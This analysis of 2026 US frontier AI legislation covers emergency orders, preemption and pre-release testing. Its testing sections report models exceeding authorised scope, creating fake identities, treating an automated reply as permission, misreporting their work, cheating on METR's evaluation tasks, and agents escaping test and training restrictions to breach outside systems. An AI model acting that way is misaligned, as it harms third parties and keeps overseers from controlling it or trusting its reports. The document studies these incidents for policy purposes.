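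IVOs report on a regular schedule that isn't tied to model releases. Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a company's precautions are acceptable, and on 10 March the company releases a far more capable model. The next regular report is due by 1 September. The IVO may notice the new abilities earlier and send a supplement, and the under secretary may order an extra assessment, but customers can use the model in the meantime. A careful IVO would try to examine important models before their release, and the bill gives it the access to do so, but it can't make the company delay a release.

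One provision forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without first filing a list of the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts with the government. The developer also pays a fee, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day. The filing contains no information about what the model can do, and the bill gives the under secretary no power to reject a complete filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

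The bill therefore imposes a stronger duty on developers to be examined than to test before release. A developer's own framework and the federal minimum requirements would determine which tests happen before release. The government could hold back a model against the developer's will only by using the emergency power.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could use the emergency power only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, so the secretary could act before anyone outside the company had used the model. An order could be partial, for example shutting off one feature or one group of customers' access. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

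The secretary can make a first order provisional and base it on a preliminary determination. The secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too pressing. For example, if the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after it began, so a secretary who decides on 10 April has five days to replace it with a final order.

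The secretary must set out the facts and main reasons for a final order in writing. If the secretary has published technical methods that bear on the danger, the findings must include an assessment that applies them. A final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it as often as necessary, each time with a new finding based on current facts, and must lift it once the risk has passed or the company has met the order's conditions.

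Companies get a hearing quickly but must wait longer for court review. At the hearing, the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, although the hearing officer may be someone the secretary has chosen. No court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington then has exclusive jurisdiction, and it can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government.

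Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order. Someone who wilfully violates one risks up to ten years in prison.

The word "imminent" determines how easily the secretary could use this power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm may be years away. A secretary could argue that any model with a serious unresolved danger qualifies. A company would reply that the power should be used only in an emergency. The definition also leaves out benefits, so a model might meet the IVO's standard because it does more good than harm, and still present a risk that justifies an order.

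In June, Anthropic's models went offline for almost three weeks after a letter that gave no details of the government's concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have kept them offline even longer before any court considered the merits. But the secretary would have had to state the grounds, describe any available remedy, notify Congress within three days and defend the decision at a hearing.

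The bill is also meant to keep the government from using the same method again. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order, and developers could sue over any other attempt. An official could try to avoid this procedure by citing a different reason. The letter to Anthropic relied on rules about exports to foreign military intelligence services, and a future secretary might insist that a similar letter was about espionage, not catastrophic risk. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of such risk, so a court would have to decide what the real reason was.

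### The November revisions

On 19 November Trahan's office announced planned changes to the bill. They would include orders requiring a company to correct problems, guaranteed access for evaluators, and government assignment of evaluators. The office had not yet released the full text.

Each of them responds to a weakness in the July text. A corrective order would add an option between an unfavourable IVO report, which a developer may ignore, and an emergency suspension, which requires an imminent catastrophe. If the government assigned evaluators, companies could not choose a lenient one. Guaranteed access could settle the argument over whether an IVO may test a model without its safeguards, if the text says which versions the guarantee covers. It is less clear whether a corrective order could delay a release or only require the developer to fix the model within 60 days while customers keep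 using it.

Lau and colleagues also report, citing Politico, that the new version would widen the rules on reporting incidents. It would also make companies disclose their work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved, and have it audited. A test tied to public release would miss this work because it happens inside the company. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

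### Who may regulate: the fight over preemption

Most of the opposition to the sponsors' work has concerned preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. Congress had already refused it twice. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress later declined to include a similar measure in a defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

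President Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. In November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, and in December he signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, a draft of the order specifically criticized SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act and planned a Justice Department task force to oppose state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states. A president can sue states and attach conditions to some grants but cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order was signed.

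Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that displacing state laws will take a bipartisan deal in Congress. The draft Great American AI Act offered such a deal. Republicans and companies would get three years without state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and Democrats would get federal safety duties.

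Two software and technology trade groups, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised its preemption clause. Some of the Democrats whom the deal was meant to win over also criticised the clause. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who had led an earlier AI task force with Obernolte, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

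One difficulty was that some laws cover both development and deployment. The draft would have left in place a state law on how companies offer chatbots to teenagers. But the Future of Privacy Forum expected the line between development and deployment to be harder to draw if that law also required companies to train or test the chatbot differently before launch. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would reach beyond catastrophic risk, affecting a California law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content.

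The July bill replaces that line with a list of three areas in which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could keep laws protecting children, rules on how states buy and use AI, and general laws on matters such as consumer protection. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies for breaking the federal rules, but their cases would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

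This narrower list clearly covers Illinois's audits and any state rule that makes a developer obtain outside certification or approval before release. But it seems to leave out most of a law like SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their own models and forbidden unreasonably risky releases. Apart from its reporting and audit requirements, such a law is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit rule. On the wording alone, the federal bill might displace California's mild disclosure law and leave the state free to pass the much stricter SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Companies would argue that Congress did not intend this, and could point to a clause on deployers that assumes states will not impose duties on model development.

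The word "new" could also cause trouble, because it might mean either obligations beyond the federal ones or only those that states adopt after the federal law passes. Under the second reading, SB 53 would survive, contrary to the sponsors' stated aim.

The most practical objection is timing. Under the July text, preemption would begin on the day of enactment and have no expiry date. Federal frameworks and compliance audits would not be due until a year later. IVO assessments would start up to a year after the under secretary first licensed an IVO able to take on work. If writing the rules took six months and issuing the first licence took six more, very large developers might not need an IVO until two years after enactment. In the meantime, California could not enforce its framework requirement. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a group that promotes outside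 audits, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. That would add little burden for companies, since large developers already have to comply with SB 53.

Trahan's November revisions would go much further by letting stricter state laws stand and displacing only weaker ones. Deadlines for incident reports are easy to compare. A federal deadline of 72 hours would replace California's 15 days, while a state that required reports within 48 hours could keep its rule. Comparing whole statutes would be harder. Illinois might require a more thorough audit than federal law does but let companies redact more of the report, and a court would need to know whether to compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

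A floor would also remove most of what industry hoped to gain. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had praised the July bill for concentrating on a few companies "through a coherent federal standard". If stricter state laws survive, a developer that sells nationwide must in practice still satisfy the strictest state on each point. Supporters of state laws see this as the advantage of a floor. The Illinois legislature had passed an audit requirement before Trahan and Obernolte released their discussion draft, and a permanent ceiling would have prevented the next state from improving on it.

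The November elections strengthened Trahan's position, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Any bill not enacted before the old Congress ends on 3 January must be reintroduced. The new majorities will still fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the bill would need the signature of a president who has spent a year demanding that the federal government end separate state rules.

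## What tests before release could show by autumn 2026

The usefulness of a testing law depends on the tests available. By autumn 2026, testers could show that a model had a dangerous skill or would go beyond its instructions, but not that it was safe. OpenAI had repaired one model and held back another after tests revealed dangerous skills or overstepping of instructions. Results could also be inconsistent, and one leading organisation got three very different scores for the same model. Some tests resulted in break-ins at outside organisations. American law did not require any of these tests, and the EU's AI Act requires evaluation but leaves most of the method open.

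### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. AISI looked at whether the model attacked software outside the scope of a security task it was working on in a simulated environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

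Unclear instructions might explain some of this, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked, so Astra was in one sense the most careful of the three, but asking for permission is not a safeguard if the model treats any reply as approval.

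The 29.2% figure doesn't predict how often customers would see such attacks, because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which AISI considered the main limitation of its results.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its safety overview for Astra describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one comparison quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. AISI found that information about earlier incidents helps testers look for such failures, but it called detecting entirely new kinds of failure an open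 problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on AISI's alignment test, though Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the unfavourable outside findings. If a law let the developer choose all the tests, officials might see only the favourable ranking.

An outside biology test of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a repair before OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio received several versions of the model, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had all the safeguards that customers would get, another lacked the separate biological filters, and a third had no biological safeguards.

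The model's training should have made it refuse dangerous requests even without the filters, but an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test.

The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the customer version would not have revealed the weakness. It would have mattered if someone had got past the filters, because the model's training was supposed to be the second line of defence. SecureBio had access from 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Customers could not read about the weakness until the public summary came out on 2 December, two weeks after the release.

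### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

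OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns the day before its annual developer conference. This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can change a release decision, even when the decision is expensive. But outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

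SB 53 requires developers to publish only when they deploy a model, so OpenAI did not have to publish the results, though some may reach California's emergency office in a confidential summary. The law therefore produces the least public information about models that developers consider too risky to release, even though those results would be especially useful to other developers and legislators.

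GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later, had a related weakness. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It may still have been far more honest than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without that model's results.

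Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* suggests why a newer model might behave worse. OpenAI had made progress against "model laziness", a tendency to make less effort when a task gets difficult, but it had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Customers might see greater persistence as a routine improvement. In June, OpenAI had proposed requiring government evaluations of new versions only above certain thresholds. If lawmakers based those thresholds on capability alone, an update like GPT-6.1 Astra could be exempt even though it behaved worse.

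### One model, three scores

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol at all (METR, 2026). METR's test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of ten hours would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

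Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
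| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A customer who wants honest work has reason to count cheating as failure. But there is also reason to count it as success, because finding a hidden flaw in a test takes skill, and a criminal using the model would not care whether it followed the rules. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

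If a statute required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under the other two methods. The developer and the regulator could each cite a reasonable reading of the same test. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures, which outside testing is supposed to check.

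Other evaluators have similar problems. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use during a test changes the agent's measured capability. A legal pass mark would therefore need rules on the computing limit and on how to treat cheating, and those rules could decide whether a model passed.

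### A test that lasted less than a year

Testers also struggle to keep their tests difficult enough. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

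Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run, so the 12 runs together probably cost around $2,000. That is trivial compared with the cost of specialists' five months of work on the network. Anyone budgeting for a testing agency should probably worry more about the cost of replacing tests than the cost of running them.

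The result has important limits. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. A company with a good security team might have stopped the same attack.

However, AISI stressed that the test showed only the models' minimum capabilities. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have produced a stronger attack. The test is therefore convincing evidence that the models have this skill, but a poor guide to its limits. AISI published the results on 1 December, when both Astra models were already on the market.

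### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological risk is harder to test because the harm depends on what a person can do in a laboratory as well as on the information a model can provide. By 2025, models had outscored most expert virologists on written questions. A more direct test is to give novices laboratory work and see whether a model helps them.

A randomised trial with 153 people did this with models from mid-2025 and found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure. The result is a reason not to assume that a model with a high exam score can turn an amateur into a competent virologist.

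The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Suppose 4 of 76 people succeeded without a model and 8 of 77 with one. The model would have roughly doubled the success rate, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. When few novices succeed, a trial of this size can detect only a large effect. A smaller effect could still matter for a catastrophic risk if millions of people used the model.

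The models in the trial are also out of date. By early autumn 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. Recruiting volunteers and waiting for their experiments to finish would be hard to fit into the 30 days that the June executive order allows for voluntary government access. Pre-release testers will mostly have to rely on written questions and expert judgement, and use occasional laboratory trials to check whether those methods are reliable.

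### What evaluators need

Evaluators can test a model better if they can see more of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, she can also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can train the model further on her own examples. White-box access gives her access to all the model's internal calculations.

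Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. A model might refuse every question about a virus and seem ignorant, then answer well after a little extra training. An evaluator with only black-box access to the customer version could therefore underestimate the model's abilities in good faith. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

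They match the three depths of access to different situations. Black-box access may be enough for a minor update, while a big jump in capability calls for grey-box access. They suggest white-box access in cases such as when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. On that view, an approval requirement would need white-box access, the deepest kind and the one companies are most reluctant to give.

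The companies' reluctance is partly reasonable. Someone with deep access might work out how the developer built the model or reconstruct some of its weights, and a leaked report on the safeguards could help criminals get around them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's access to what she needs, and recording what she does. Banks and drug companies already let inspectors see secret material under similar rules.

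Evaluators also need time. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period delays release, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so the evaluator's report may describe a version that nobody will use. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra and was given new versions halfway through.

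More access does not always produce a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and compared their performance on three tasks. They varied each auditor's access to a model's inner workings, the number of queries it could make, and the auditor's size, as a measure of its computing power.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped a good deal, but access to the model's internals helped little, because the difference shows in the model's outputs.

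In the second task, a developer sometimes cheated by giving the auditor the model's response to a different question. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made, but it did better when it could see internal data.

The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, an auditor with 3,000 examples but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer and 100 examples, it scored 0.92. With that layer and 3,000 examples, it scored 0.98. With the most data and full access, the auditor's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when it was tested on kinds of lies absent from its training data. The drop fits AISI's warning about new kinds of failure.

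These experiments used small classifiers and four language models with public weights, and none measured a dangerous capability, so the results don't show how much access a bioweapons test needs. They do suggest that a right of access is of little use without money for queries and computing, and that a law should match both access and funding to the question the auditor has to answer.

An evaluator also needs to be free to publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on Sol. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential material, and that OpenAI did not make it change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A statute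 could protect trade secrets without letting the company veto conclusions.

### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cyber security test escaped from the test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

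Outsiders then had little opportunity to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A law on release testing might give evaluators generous access to a new product but no rights after an accident during development.

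California's SB 53 was in force, but Goyal and colleagues note that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law's provision on models that deceive their developers does not cover deception in a test designed to provoke it. The incident legally counted as part of such a test, even though the attack on an outside company was real.

The harm happened during testing, so a duty that begins at deployment would have come too late. This applies to SB 53's transparency report and to the government evaluation that OpenAI proposed in June. Even the stricter state bills, SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, had this gap, because they did not count evaluation as use of a model. The drafters presumably wanted to avoid a circular rule requiring developers to test a model before testing it, but they seem not to have considered that a test could itself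 be dangerous.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI lost control of tests. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, after a configuration error left a testing environment connected to the internet. While AISI was comparing two simulated networks, its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

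AISI's exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. The institute gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, notes that the instructions did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use that access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI later ran its Zero Energy test with the internet off. Turning it off is safer but makes the test less like a real attack.

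AISI's experience complicates the case for leaving all testing to the government. A mandate would give more organisations access to unrestricted models, including some with less experience than AISI, and each would need a secure place to run them. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI accepts that models with such advanced hacking skills need safeguards during development as well as before deployment. A testing law could require everyone who runs the tests to have safeguards too.

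### Which duties the evidence can support

The evidence is good enough to justify giving outside testers the unrestricted model for a guaranteed minimum period before release. SecureBio found a weakness that was not visible in the customer version, and OpenAI had time to repair it. The developer should not choose all the tests, because AISI and OpenAI ranked the same two models in opposite orders. Laws could also require developers and evaluators to publish how they scored a test, since Sol's result was 11.3 hours under one way of counting and more than 270 under another.

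Lawmakers could also attach consequences to a clear finding of danger. A model that breaks into a well-protected network in 12 out of 12 attempts plainly has the skill to do so, and that result could support an order to add safeguards or to limit who gets the model. The law would have to give the developer a chance to prove that real networks have better defences or that its safeguards will hold.

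A fixed score that every model must stay below is much harder to defend. METR's three figures show that the result can depend on the scoring rule, and Zero Energy went from unsolved to routine within one generation of models. If legislators want a numerical limit, they would do better to let an agency set it and replace the test often. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as its predecessor fails for the same reason as letting developers choose their own tests. The result can depend on who runs the test, as it did for Astra.

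Current tests also can't support a certificate that a model is safe. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The trial with novices is about as close as anyone has come to measuring one part of that probability, and it could not reliably distinguish a model that doubles an amateur's chances from one that makes no difference. An authority with approval power would face the same uncertainty, and would have to trust the developer's judgement or hold back most new models. Legislators might reasonably choose the second course if they fear a catastrophe much more than a delay, but that choice would rest on their own judgement about risk rather than on test results.

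Rules on how to run dangerous tests depend much less on the science. A law could require developers, private evaluators and government laboratories to isolate the models they test, monitor them continuously and report any escape, even if no one is hurt. Such rules would have to cover training too. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI had taken a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents as the likely source.

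## Proposals for power to stop a release, September to December 2026

After the summer's incidents, several proposals in Washington went beyond testing and dealt with who could stop a model. Three senators negotiated a bill that would let the government block a release, and a group of Democrats tried to pass one creating an AI Safety Board. Anthropic circulated a draft under which only a federal judge could suspend a model. None had become law by early December 2026. The only document that President Trump and the leading companies signed, the White House Accord of 29 September, is voluntary.

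### The Senate talks and why they stalled

The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September. Most of what is known about their draft comes from Reuters, which spoke to two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the main terms.

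The draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. SB 1047 contained a similar duty, but it also listed what a court should consider when judging whether a developer had taken enough care. Without such a list, a company whose precautions failed could argue that it had pursued the goal in good faith. This may be why the senators also discussed using government auditors and letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions.

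The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court only after the block took effect. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. They meant to cover only the models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models.

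On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 16 September, the chance of Congress acting before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. The House had only that week left before its election break, so even a quick deal in the Senate was very unlikely to become law before the elections.

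By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill. Any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress. Cruz had already cancelled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

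Two disputes probably hurt the draft most. One was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz was wary of giving the Commerce Department too much authority. The other was over preemption, because the draft would have overridden state AI laws that most Democrats wanted to keep.

Republican leaders also gave the negotiators little encouragement. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" on 14 September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN.

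### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. The bill did not yet have a number, and the Senate never voted on its contents.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored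 the bill, and Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey spoke in favour of it.

The 45-day period is longer than the one in Trump's June order, which allows the government up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. It contains about 32 working days, well above the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and was still sending SecureBio new versions on 6 November. Under Warner's rule, the board would have needed access by 3 October, 45 days before release, and might have spent weeks testing a version that customers never got. A statute could require developers to hand over later versions too, but it would have to specify which changes restart the 45-day period.

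The reported terms give the board no power to reject a model. Its strongest tool would be its standards, because a developer would break the law by releasing a model that violated an enforceable standard. The bill could be stricter than the FRONTIER Act or much milder, depending on standards that nobody has written yet. Its reporting rules for ordinary incidents are more lenient than existing state law, since California gives developers 15 days to report and New York will give them 72 hours.

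Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible". Schatz argued that companies heading for enormous stock market flotations could not be expected to put safety ahead of their share price. Cruz replied that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws.

Cruz also complained about haste. He had a point, because unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without a committee vote or any chance to amend the bill. But the committee he chairs had just given up on acting before the election, so there was no slower process for senators to join.

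Some Republicans did want compulsory tests. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their own AI bill. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Hawley argued in the Washington Post that models should have to undergo national security testing before deployment.

### A kill switch and a voluntary accord

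The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that are already running. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model's operations and shut the system down completely.

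The Homeland Security Department could order anything from slowing a model down to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day. Accounts differ on which systems the power would cover. Lieu's office describes it as covering systems that could cause catastrophic harm, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as covering systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would mean it applied much later.

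The bill's main value is that a company could carry out a stop order quickly. A shutdown mechanism cannot stop copies of a model that people outside the company have downloaded, so it cannot replace a check before release.

The White House Accord is less demanding for companies. It makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely and states that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that the measures include internal and external auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, only the company itself can hold back a model under it.

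Trump presented this as enough. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, he told reporters that the executives broadly agreed on "self-regulation" and that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation automatically. But those agencies mainly investigate after someone may have broken the law, and they don't check models before release. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that Johnson said Congress did not need to "hyper-regulate" AI and risk losing the race to China, while Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded "real guardrails".

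### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill on 5 November as an early, private draft.

The draft puts the ideas in Anthropic's June framework into legal form. Baker Botts cites the framework's thresholds to describe which developers of very large models would be covered, namely those with annual AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion. The draft itself may set different thresholds.

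Unlike SB 53, the draft would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks. They would also have to publish safety plans, report publicly on new models, protect whistleblowers, maintain a security programme, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

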